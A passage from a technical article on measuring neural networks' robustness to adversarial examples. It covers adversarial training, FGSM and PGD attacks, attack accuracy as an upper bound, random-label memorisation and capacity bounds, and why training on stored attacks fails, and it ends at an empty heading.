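# How neural networks memorise the attacks they are trained on, and what their capacity to fit random data says about robustness results

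## What does accuracy against an attack measure?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. The best-known cases are images. Adding a faint pattern that no person would notice can make a neural network mistake a dog it had correctly identified for an aeroplane. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, includes stop signs misread as speed-limit signs among the known cases. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs with their original labels. This helps, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, judge that after a decade of work networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision.

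Adversarial training can also produce a network that classifies one attack's examples almost perfectly but fails against any stronger attack. A single accuracy figure rarely reveals this, because the figure depends on the attack as much as on the network.

Most of the experiments use small standard image sets. CIFAR-10 holds colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. MNIST holds greyscale handwritten digits. A model's *clean accuracy* is the share of unchanged images it classifies correctly. For attacks, the experimenter also sets a *perturbation budget*, written ε (epsilon), which is the largest change the attacker may make, usually a maximum per pixel. The customary budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may move up or down by at most 8. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains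 that researchers choose these limits so that no allowed change should alter an image's true label.

*Robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a named attack. Its ideal version, worst-case accuracy, counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under every change the budget allows. The attacker in these tests is normally "white-box", with full knowledge of the network and its weights. This assumption favours the attacker because, according to NIST, the aim is to test a system against the worst adversary it could meet.

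Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. On the public leaderboard RobustBench (Croce et al.), an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network scores 94.78% clean and 0.0% under attack. In April 2026 the top entry scored 93.68% clean and 73.71% under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) reports that the 98 defended models in the same category averaged 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy. The defence also lowers accuracy on unchanged images, where these models scored on average about 7.6 points below the same or a similar architecture without adversarial training.

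### Training against the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another nested inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here x is an input, y its label, θ the network's weights and δ the attacker's change. The norm ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute value of any entry in δ. The loss L grows as the network gives less probability to the right label. The inner step (the max) holds the weights fixed and searches the changes within the budget for the one that raises the loss most, as an attacker does. The outer step (the min) holds the attacked inputs fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them.

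The training program alternates the two steps many thousands of times. It draws a batch of images, attacks each one against the current weights, updates the weights on the attacked batch and draws another. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, supports this procedure by showing that, for smooth functions, the gradient at the true inner maximum gives the outer step a valid downhill direction. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues still used this method because the loss fell steadily.

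If someone solved this problem exactly and the loss came out near zero, the network would be robust by definition, because its loss would be small for *every* allowed change. The hard part is finding the maximum. A network's loss has many separate peaks as a function of the input, and Croce and colleagues point out that computing worst-case accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Researchers instead run an attack, a procedure that returns one candidate change per input, and treat the loss at that change as if it were the maximum.

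### FGSM and PGD

The cheapest such procedure is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which shows for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and then moves every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

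$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

A small linear classifier shows how FGSM works. Suppose it takes four numbers as input, has weights w = (2, −1, 3, −2), and outputs +1 when the score w·x is positive and −1 when it is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6) has the label +1, and the classifier labels it correctly because its score is 1.0 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.3. With the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), the gradient with respect to x is about −0.43 times w, so its signs are (−, +, −, +). With ε = 0.05, FGSM adds ε times these signs to x, which gives (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65). The new score is 0.90 − 0.45 + 0.75 − 1.30 = −0.1, so the classifier outputs −1.

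No entry moved by more than 0.05, yet the score fell by 0.4, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.05 × 8). That sum grows with the number of inputs, so many changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score. For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 inputs and a budget of 8/255, the same attack shifts the score by about 96 times the average absolute weight. Goodfellow and colleagues tried FGSM on a linear classifier that told handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. With a budget of 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack raised the error rate to 99%.

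For a linear classifier FGSM is exact: the harmful direction is the same everywhere, so no other change within the budget does more damage. In a deep network the gradient varies from point to point, and one big step along the slope at x can land somewhere quite harmless. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

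The step size is α, and Π moves any pixel that has left the budget back to its nearest edge. Mądry and colleagues start from a random point inside the budget. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of size 2 inside a budget of 8, on the 0-to-255 scale. Researchers usually add the number of steps to the attack's name, as in PGD-7 or PGD-20.

Is PGD a fair stand-in for the true maximum? Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, while granting that isolated higher peaks might exist. The conjecture was optimistic about PGD as people actually run it. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to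 its fixed step size and to the loss it tries to raise. (The loss is itself only a proxy for misclassification, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) likewise cites evidence that attacks built on such proxies overestimate robustness.)

AutoAttack runs four attacks: two versions of PGD that set their own step size and use different losses; FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification; and Square Attack, which searches at random without gradients. An input counts as correctly classified only if all four fail on it.

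### Why every attack gives an upper bound

Take any model and any set of inputs. If the model classifies an input correctly under every allowed change, then it certainly does so under the one change that a particular attack happened to return. The reverse need not hold. Counting over all the inputs gives

$$A_{\text{worst}} \;\le\; A_{\text{attack}}$$

for every attack that stays within the budget. Accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the weaker the attack, the looser the bound.

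The four-input classifier shows how loose this bound can be. If an attack changes each input by the full 0.05 but chooses each sign at random, only one of the sixteen sign patterns pushes the score below zero. The classifier is therefore correct fifteen times out of sixteen under this attack, but always wrong under FGSM. Training on random changes also does little to protect against FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on images with random noise of the full budget in every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise.

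In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) treat the loss under a given attack as a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and call the difference the model's "obscurity" to that attack. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where the average loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate that becomes more precise with more data. The loss under an attack can only underestimate the worst case, and reducing that bias takes a better attack rather than more test images. When they attacked published defences without using gradients, the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 defence called PixelDefend fell from 75% to below 10%, and that of a defence that cleaned up ImageNet photographs before classification fell from 75% to 0%.

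This affects training as well as testing. When an attack replaces the exact inner maximisation, the outer step minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and that bound can fall without the worst-case loss falling. The training loss can therefore go down because the network has become more robust, or only because it has become harder for that attack to break.

The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues shows how much the choice of attack decides. It trained against PGD-7, and every figure below comes from test images with a budget of 8:

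| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| PGD-7, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
| FGSM, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 85.6% |
| FGSM, computed on a separately trained copy | 67.0% |
| PGD-7, computed on a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD-7, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD-20, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |

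So the same weights yield anything from 86% to 46%, depending on the attack and how long it runs. Each figure is a valid upper bound on worst-case accuracy, but only the lowest is much use for estimating it. Croce and Hein report that AutoAttack later reduced accuracy to 44.04% on the released version of the network, which has 87.14% clean accuracy. This was a small further drop by the standards of the time. Across 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers in all but one case, and in 13 cases the difference was more than ten points.

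Accuracy under AutoAttack is also an upper bound on robust accuracy. One RobustBench entry scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but adding attacks computed on the network it was built from lowered this to 64.20%. Salvatore and colleagues point out more generally that an attack nobody has discovered yet may always lower accuracy further.

Certified methods give a lower bound on worst-case accuracy by proving, for some inputs, that no allowed change can alter the answer. One network on the leaderboard, trained for certification, has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%, so its worst-case accuracy must lie between the two. However, its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Croce and colleagues say the proofs often badly underestimate the robustness of networks that weren't trained for certification, so most of the field uses only the upper bounds from attacks.

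### New inputs and new attacks

Someone who trains a network against an attack *a* typically watches its accuracy on attacked training images. What they would like to know is its worst-case accuracy on new images. The difference between the two splits exactly into two parts:

$$A_{\text{train}}(a) - A_{\text{test}}(\text{worst}) = \big[A_{\text{train}}(a) - A_{\text{test}}(a)\big] + \big[A_{\text{test}}(a) - A_{\text{test}}(\text{worst})\big]$$

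The left-hand bracket measures generalisation from training images to new images under the same attack, which suffers when a network merely stores individual examples. The right-hand bracket measures generalisation from the training attack to other attacks on the same images. For the Mądry network in the table, the right-hand bracket is at least 4.2 points, the drop in accuracy from PGD-7 to PGD-20.

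A network can generalise to new images without generalising to new attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on a mixture of clean images and FGSM examples, recomputing the examples as the weights changed, and its error on FGSM versions of test images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Stored examples cannot explain the gain, because the network had never seen the test images. But the attack was still FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues found that the networks they trained on FGSM with large perturbation budgets had no robustness to PGD. Testing on held-out images is the standard safeguard against memorised examples, but it cannot show that a network has fitted one attack if the test images are perturbed in the same way as the training images.

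## How do networks fit random labels?

Held-out images are a safeguard because a network can fit its training images without learning anything that carries over to new ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave every training image a random label and trained standard networks on these images and labels. Nothing in the images predicts the labels, so a network can get them right only by memorising them image by image, which doesn't help it label new images.

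### The random-label test

Zhang and colleagues started from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, and compared six versions of it:

- True labels: the original data.
- Partly corrupted labels: each label has a probability p of giving way to a random class.
- Random labels: every label is random.
- Shuffled pixels: one fixed rearrangement of the pixels, the same for all training and test images.
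- Random pixels: a different rearrangement for each image.
- Gaussian noise: no image at all, only random pixel values with the same mean and variance as the real ones.

The random labels stayed fixed throughout training, so the network trained on the same pairs of image and label on every pass through the data. The training settings were the same as for true labels. The runs below used no regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting).

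| Network | Weights | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (small) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (small) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

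With ten classes, guessing gives 10%. So all four networks learned nearly every random label and nothing of use on new images.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. With random labels, the network reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. They had not tuned the training for random labels and thought that some tuning might bring the training accuracy to 100%.

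Fitting random labels took longer than fitting true ones, but only by a small constant factor. The networks also fitted the scrambled images and the pure noise. Training even started to converge sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real photographs with random labels, perhaps because noise images differ more from one another than two photographs of cats do, and so are easier to label differently. With partly corrupted labels, the networks fitted the whole training set at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. They were evidently learning the remaining signal and memorising the false labels as well.

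Regularisation did surprisingly little to stop this. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, left Inception and the deeper fully connected network at 100% on random labels and the shallower one at 99.21%. AlexNet was the exception: with weight decay it failed to converge on random labels, though it had reached 99.82% without. Whether a network can fit noise therefore depends on the training recipe as well as the architecture. Zhang and colleagues also tried data augmentation, which alters each image afresh on every pass. With longer training, Inception still reached 99.93% under random cropping and 99.28% under random flips and rotations. (These alterations were random, so the runs leave open what happens to random labels under adversarial training.)

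Regularisation helped networks trained on true labels to generalise, but it was not essential. Turning it all off on ImageNet lowered test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, which is still about 600 times the accuracy of random guessing.

### Why the classical bounds become uninformative

Statistical learning theory offers guarantees that a model's error on new data will be close to its error on the training data. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that these guarantees depend on the *capacity* of a class of models, which is roughly how flexibly the class can fit any data. For a neural network, the class contains every function that some setting of the weights produces. If the class's capacity is small enough for the amount of training data, then with high probability every function in it has nearly the same error on that data as on new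 data.

One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points on which the class can produce every possible pattern of two labels. Another is the Rademacher complexity, which is close to being a random-label test in mathematical form:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{h \text{ in } \mathcal{H}} \frac{\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)}{n}\Big]$$

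Here 𝓗 is the class, x₁ to xₙ are the training inputs, each σᵢ is a fair coin flip worth +1 or −1, and each function h answers +1 or −1. The average inside the brackets is 1 if h matches all the flips and 0 if it matches half. The maximum takes the best-matching function in the class, and the expectation 𝔼 averages over all the ways the coins can fall. A standard bound then holds, with probability at least 1 − δ, for every h in the class at once:

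$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \hat{\mathfrak{R}}_n(\mathcal{H}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

If the class can fit nearly any random labelling, the complexity is close to 1. The bound then limits the error on new data only to about 100%, which is uninformative. The VC dimension doesn't give a useful bound either, because a class that can fit every labelling of n points has a dimension of at least n. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, but Zhang and colleagues expect the same behaviour on two-class versions of the problem.

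The same problem also affects any bound that depends only on the architecture, the images and the training procedure, because such a bound is the same for true labels and random ones. It has to cover the 90-point gap between training and test accuracy that Inception showed on random labels, so it cannot guarantee a gap smaller than 90 points on true labels, where the actual gap was about 14. Zhang and colleagues make this objection to *uniform stability*, which measures the most that replacing one training example can change a training algorithm's output, over all possible data.

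In the random-label runs, ordinary training reached functions that fit noise. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that this undercuts the natural reply that training reaches only a small, well-behaved part of the function class, so that *effective* capacity is low even though nominal capacity is enormous. They add that the theorems still hold. A guarantee for every possible data distribution requires low capacity, but a network without that guarantee may still do well on a particular distribution.

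### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that this ability does not require an exotic or very large network. For any n distinct points with d coordinates each, a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any n target values exactly. The network uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on a positive number and turn a negative one into zero:

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max\big(\langle a, z\rangle - b_j,\, 0\big)$$

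The vector a has d entries, and there are n thresholds b and n output weights w, for a total of 2n + d parameters. The count is low because all the hidden units share a.

The proof first turns each point zᵢ into a single number xᵢ = ⟨a, zᵢ⟩. Two different points get the same number only if a is perpendicular to the difference between them. Finitely many pairs rule out only finitely many hyperplanes of choices for a, and these cannot fill the space, so some a gives every point its own number. Put the points in increasing order of these numbers, and place one threshold just below each:

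$$b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$$

The requirement that the network output yᵢ at point i, for every i, is now a system of n linear equations, Aw = y, with Aᵢⱼ = max(xᵢ − bⱼ, 0). Whenever j is greater than i, the threshold bⱼ lies above xᵢ and the entry is zero. So A is lower triangular, and its diagonal entries xᵢ − bᵢ are all positive. Such a matrix is invertible, which means that output weights exist for any targets y. One can find them in order, from w₁ to wₙ. ∎

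Take three points on a line, at 1, 2 and 3, with labels 1, 0 and 1. Let a = 1 and put the thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
0.5\,w_1 &= 1\\
1.5\,w_1 + 0.5\,w_2 &= 0\\
2.5\,w_1 + 1.5\,w_2 + 0.5\,w_3 &= 1
\end{aligned}$$

The first equation gives w₁ = 2. The second becomes 3 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third becomes 5 − 9 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10. The network has 2n + d = 7 weights, and it would fit any other three labels equally well with different values of w.

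For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000 and d = 3,072, the construction needs 103,072 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the table. It also works for adversarial examples computed in advance, since these are only more data points. Fitting every training image and one stored adversarial example of each takes 4n + d weights, or 203,072, provided all the images differ.

The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist. Zhang and colleagues showed by experiment, on other architectures, that gradient descent finds a fit in practice. The theorem also guarantees nothing about the output away from the n points, and fitting a label at a point is much easier than fitting it at every point nearby. In the three-point network, suppose an output above 0.5 counts as label 1. At 3 the output is correctly 1, but at 2.9 it is 4.8 − 8.4 + 4 = 0.4, so the label has already flipped,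 even though the nearest training point with label 0 is a full unit from 3.

### What networks do with true labels

A network that can memorise a dataset won't necessarily do so when there are patterns to learn instead. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn data with and without such patterns, using MNIST and CIFAR-10. They reasoned that all examples should be about equally hard to fit for a network that only stores them, but that some should be easier than others for a network that learns patterns.

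To check this, they trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, the networks got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise in place of the images, the examples differed about as much as they would by chance. With random labels on real images, they differed more than that, which suggests that the networks were still using some features the images shared.

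Enlarging the dataset slowed training much more when the data contained noise. This makes sense if each noise example is one more item to store, while a new real example mostly repeats patterns the network has already found. Arpit and colleagues also measured how strongly each training example influenced the later loss. On real data a few examples had a large influence, but on random data nearly all of them did.

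Perhaps the most useful finding is that networks learn simple general patterns first and memorise afterwards. When Arpit and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the false labels. During that fall, more of the held-out images also came to have a nearby point that the network classified differently, which is early evidence that fitting wrong labels may harm robustness.

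They also qualified the earlier finding on regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, could make networks fit random labels less well with little loss of accuracy on real data, especially when combined with adversarial training. This is consistent with the result from Zhang and colleagues, whose ImageNet network still reached 91.18% on random labels with dropout and weight decay, because regularisation can slow memorisation considerably without preventing it.

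The experiments trained small networks on small images. Arpit and colleagues also define memorisation as whatever networks do when they train on noise. Their comparisons therefore show that learning real data is a different process, but they don't measure how much of a real dataset a network stores while learning it.

A network trained on random labels can still learn about the structure of the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. In some set-ups, the second round went faster than training from scratch, even when the new images had true labels. They traced part of the gain to the first layer, whose weights had lined up with the main directions in which patches of the images vary, which can happen without labels.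 In other set-ups, the second round went more slowly because the later layers had become too specialised to the first set of labels.

Data augmentation makes the division between layers much sharper. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random labels with crops, colour changes and blends of two images. They then discarded the last layers and classified each test image by the true labels of the 20 training images that the remaining layers represented most similarly. On CIFAR-10 this gave 76.2% accuracy, compared with 12.4% after training on random labels without augmentation and 40.6% for an untrained network. The complete network still fitted every random label. The earlier layers had learned to recognise versions of the same image, and the last few layers attached the arbitrary labels. Anagnostidis and colleagues think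 that the network had too little capacity to store every altered version separately, so it had to use what the versions had in common. A network can therefore learn quite useful features while fitting meaningless labels perfectly, and its training accuracy alone does not show whether it has done so.

### Did generalisation need rethinking?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody had yet found a precise formal measure under which such enormous networks are simple. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that suitable measures had existed for decades and that much plainer models behave the same way. One example is a polynomial of order 150 with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. It fits simple data with a simple curve, because low-order terms are penalised least, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. Another is a Gaussian process, a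 classical statistical method that predicts from the similarity between inputs. On CIFAR-10 with partly altered labels, it fits the training set perfectly, and its test performance declines gradually as more labels are altered, as in the experiments with neural networks.

Wilson's theoretical point is that a useful bound should depend on the function that training actually found, rather than on everything the network could have become. For error rates, one such bound is

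$$R(h) \;\le\; \hat{R}(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

where R(h) is the error on new data, R̂(h) is the training error, and P(h) is a weight that one assigns to each possible function before seeing the data, with all the weights adding up to 1 at most. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, then ln(1/P(h)) is roughly 0.69 times the number of bits in the compressed network.

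Suppose a network trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 compresses to 10,000 bits. The square root is then about 0.26, so the error on new images is at most 26 percentage points above the training error. Random labels rule out such compression. Each label in ten classes carries log₂10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so a network that reproduces all 50,000 must take up about 166,000 bits on average under any encoding. The square root then exceeds 1, and the bound correctly gives no guarantee. Unlike Rademacher complexity, compressed size distinguishes learning from memorising. It can also give useful bounds. Wilson cites one of 16.6% on the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of weights, at 95% confidence.

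Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such bounds are valid but doubt that they explain much. In the classical theory, a theorem connects the low capacity of a class to good generalisation without assuming that the world is simple. In the newer accounts, training picks simple functions from a huge class, but simplicity depends on the language of description, since an encoding that makes one function short makes another long. Compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit real data happen to be short in the chosen encoding, which is an assumption about the data. Zhang and colleagues had met a similar problem with linear models, where gradient descent tends to find the solution with the smallest weights. On MNIST, preprocessing the images differently raised the norm of that solution from about 220 to 390 but halved the test error.

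The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Wilson is right that one can certify a particular network after training it, using mathematics that predates deep learning. Why networks trained on photographs are compressible is a separate question, and Sterkenburg and colleagues seem right that calling them "simple" does more to restate the problem than to solve it. On either view, training accuracy alone is not sufficient evidence. Wilson's bound also requires the network's compressed size, and it covers new inputs from the same source, not the worst change an attacker could make to them.

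### How many bits a weight can hold

Random data can also show how much a network can store. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-2-style language models on strings of random tokens, the units of text that such models read. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704 bits. Because the tokens were independent, learning earlier strings could not help a model predict new ones.

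After training, Morris and colleagues calculated how many bits they would need to encode the dataset using the model's predictions. A model that has stored a string assigns it a high probability, so a good code can write it in very few bits. The number of bits saved this way is the amount the model has memorised. They repeated this with larger and larger datasets. The model memorised small datasets completely, but beyond a certain size the amount memorised stopped growing, and they took the highest amount as the model's capacity.

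Capacity rose almost in proportion to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, or about 36,000 strings. Training at 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss weight settings that would store more. Models trained on real text also memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. As the dataset grew further, they memorised less of it and relied more on general patterns.

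The figure varies between experiments. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a similar method to random labels in another family of small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and found about 0.78 bits per weight. The difference may come from the task, the architecture or the training, so neither number can safely be applied to image networks. As a rough comparison, the small Inception network in the CIFAR-10 experiment stored 166,000 bits of random labels in 1.65 million weights, or about 0.1 bits per weight. If its capacity was close to either estimate, the 50,000 labels used only a small part of it.

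## How can a network pass a fixed attack without being robust?

A network that can fit 50,000 random labels can presumably also fit 50,000 attacked images, as long as those images stay the same throughout training. Fitting them does not make it robust. A network can also learn to pass an attack that is rerun against its current weights at every training step, if the attack is predictable enough.

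### Stored adversarial examples

Adversarial training takes the least compute when it attacks each training image once, against an existing network, and saves the results. The 2n + d construction can fit these stored adversarial examples as extra data points, and they cover almost none of the changes the budget allows. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 whole-number values. One image therefore has up to 17³⁰⁷² allowed versions, a number with 3,780 digits, and a stored set contains one or perhaps ten of them.

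The three-point network, which was fitted to the points 1, 2 and 3 with labels 1, 0 and 1, passes one fixed attack and fails another. An output above 0.5 counts as label 1. Suppose the attacker may move each point by up to 0.3. The network is 100% correct if every point moves right by 0.3, but 0% correct if every point moves left by 0.3. A classifier that answers 0 between 1.5 and 2.5, and 1 everywhere else, would be robust to both shifts, because the points are one unit apart.

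FGSM finds the harmful direction here. The network's output rises from left to right at 1 and 3 and falls at 2, so a move to the left lowers the output where the label is 1 and raises it where the label is 0. Now store the three left-shifted points with their correct labels and fit all six points with the same construction. This takes 13 weights. With each threshold 0.2 below its point, the outputs are as follows:

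| Network | Shift | Output for point 1 (label 1) | Output for point 2 (label 0) | Output for point 3 (label 1) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to three clean points | Right | 1.6 | −1.2 | 2.8 | 3 of 3 |
| Fitted to three clean points | Left | 0.4 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0 of 3 |
| Fitted to clean and left-shifted points | Left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Fitted to clean and left-shifted points | Right | 0.25 | −0.19 | 0.02 | 1 of 3 |

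The new network passes the stored attack perfectly, but it fails on two right-shifted points that the old network classified correctly. Its output slopes downward at 1 and 3, so rerunning FGSM against the new weights moves those two points right instead of left and succeeds on both.

Adversarial examples for real networks also depend on the weights that the attack used. In the MNIST experiment of 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that FGSM examples computed on an ordinarily trained network fooled that network 89.4% of the time, but fooled the adversarially trained network only 19.6% of the time. Examples computed on the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. A stored set of examples from the ordinary network would therefore have been a poor test of the adversarially trained one.

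FGSM computed on the adversarially trained network itself gave an error rate of 17.9%, slightly less than the 19.6% from the other network's examples. An attack with full access to a network should do at least as well as one computed on another network, so FGSM was probably failing to find some changes that would have caused errors.

Storing the output of a stronger attack doesn't solve the problem, because strong attacks tend to be more specific to one set of weights. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) compared two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Of the FGSM examples that fooled one network, 56 to 58% also fooled the other. The figure was 13 to 15% for a many-step attack that fooled its own target almost every time.

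### Does a stored set fail because of memorisation?

In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) tested a stored set directly, as a control in a study of fairness. Their models predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as age, education and occupation. The attacker may change six numerical columns, including age and hours worked per week, and the attacker's budget is measured in standard deviations of each column.

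Some models trained on the clean records plus ten PGD copies of each, computed against a frozen, ordinarily trained model. Others trained on PGD examples recomputed against their current weights in every batch. Each finished model was then tested with a new PGD attack. The scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%.

| Model | Training | Clean | PGD, budget 0.1 | PGD, budget 0.3 |
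|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Clean records only | 76.45% | 73.08% | 64.12% |
| Logistic regression | With stored examples | 69.56% | 54.98% | 29.58% |
| Logistic regression | With regenerated examples | 74.02% | 73.28% | 71.88% |
| Small neural network | Clean records only | 78.27% | 73.77% | 62.75% |
| Small neural network | With stored examples | 78.61% | 34.12% | 4.45% |
| Small neural network | With regenerated examples | 77.53% | 76.61% | 74.20% |

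Training on stored examples left both models much less robust than having no defence. The neural network trained this way has the highest clean accuracy in the table and the lowest accuracy under attack. The figures are averages over three runs, and Rivas and Frank did not keep the separate runs for the stored sets, so the spread is unknown. But at the larger budget, the two models scored 35 and 58 points below the undefended models, while the other models varied by about half a point between runs.

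Memorisation doesn't explain the logistic regression result, because logistic regression can't memorise a dataset of this size. It is a linear classifier with 102 weights and a constant, so it can fit arbitrary labels on at most 103 points, and the training set had 27,132 records. Even the neural network, with one hidden layer of 64 units, had only about 6,700 weights.

A better explanation is that the models learned the attack's pattern. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let v be the weights of the frozen linear model. Every step of PGD on that model moves a record in the direction −y·sign(v), which is the same for all records with the same label. So if the attack moves each column by ε, it adds one fixed pattern to the records of all the high earners and the reverse of that pattern to everyone else's. A new model with weights w and constant b classifies a record correctly when its margin,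 y(w·x + b), is positive. The two kinds of attack change this margin differently:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{stored attack:}\quad & y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\, w\cdot\operatorname{sign}(v)\\
\text{regenerated attack:}\quad & y(w\cdot x+b)-\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1
\end{aligned}$$

Here ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights of the six columns the attacker can change. Training against the regenerated attack discourages large weights, as Goodfellow and colleagues showed for FGSM, although this effect fades once the predictions are confident enough. Training against the stored attack penalises only w·sign(v). The model can make this term negative, so that the stored change helps it, while ‖w‖₁ grows and leaves the model more vulnerable to a new attack.

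The four-input classifier from the FGSM example shows how this can happen. Its weights were v = (2, −1, 3, −2), and FGSM changed x = (0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6), with label +1, to (0.45, 0.45, 0.25, 0.65). Suppose that training on such stored examples produces the weights w = (−3, 2, 1, 1) with no constant. The new classifier scores the clean input 0.2 and the stored example 0.45, so it labels both correctly. But rerunning FGSM against w changes x to (0.55, 0.35, 0.25, 0.55), which scores −0.15, so the classifier mislabels it.

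This explanation fits the logistic regression results, but Rivas and Frank do not report accuracy on the stored copies, which would test it directly. It may also apply to the neural network. At the largest budget, FGSM and PGD reduced the undefended network's balanced accuracy to almost the same level (62.77% and 62.75%), which suggests that the network behaved much like a linear model over such short distances. Training on a stored attack can therefore fail as a defence because the network memorises the examples or because it learns a pattern, and a large image network may do both.

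### Label leaking

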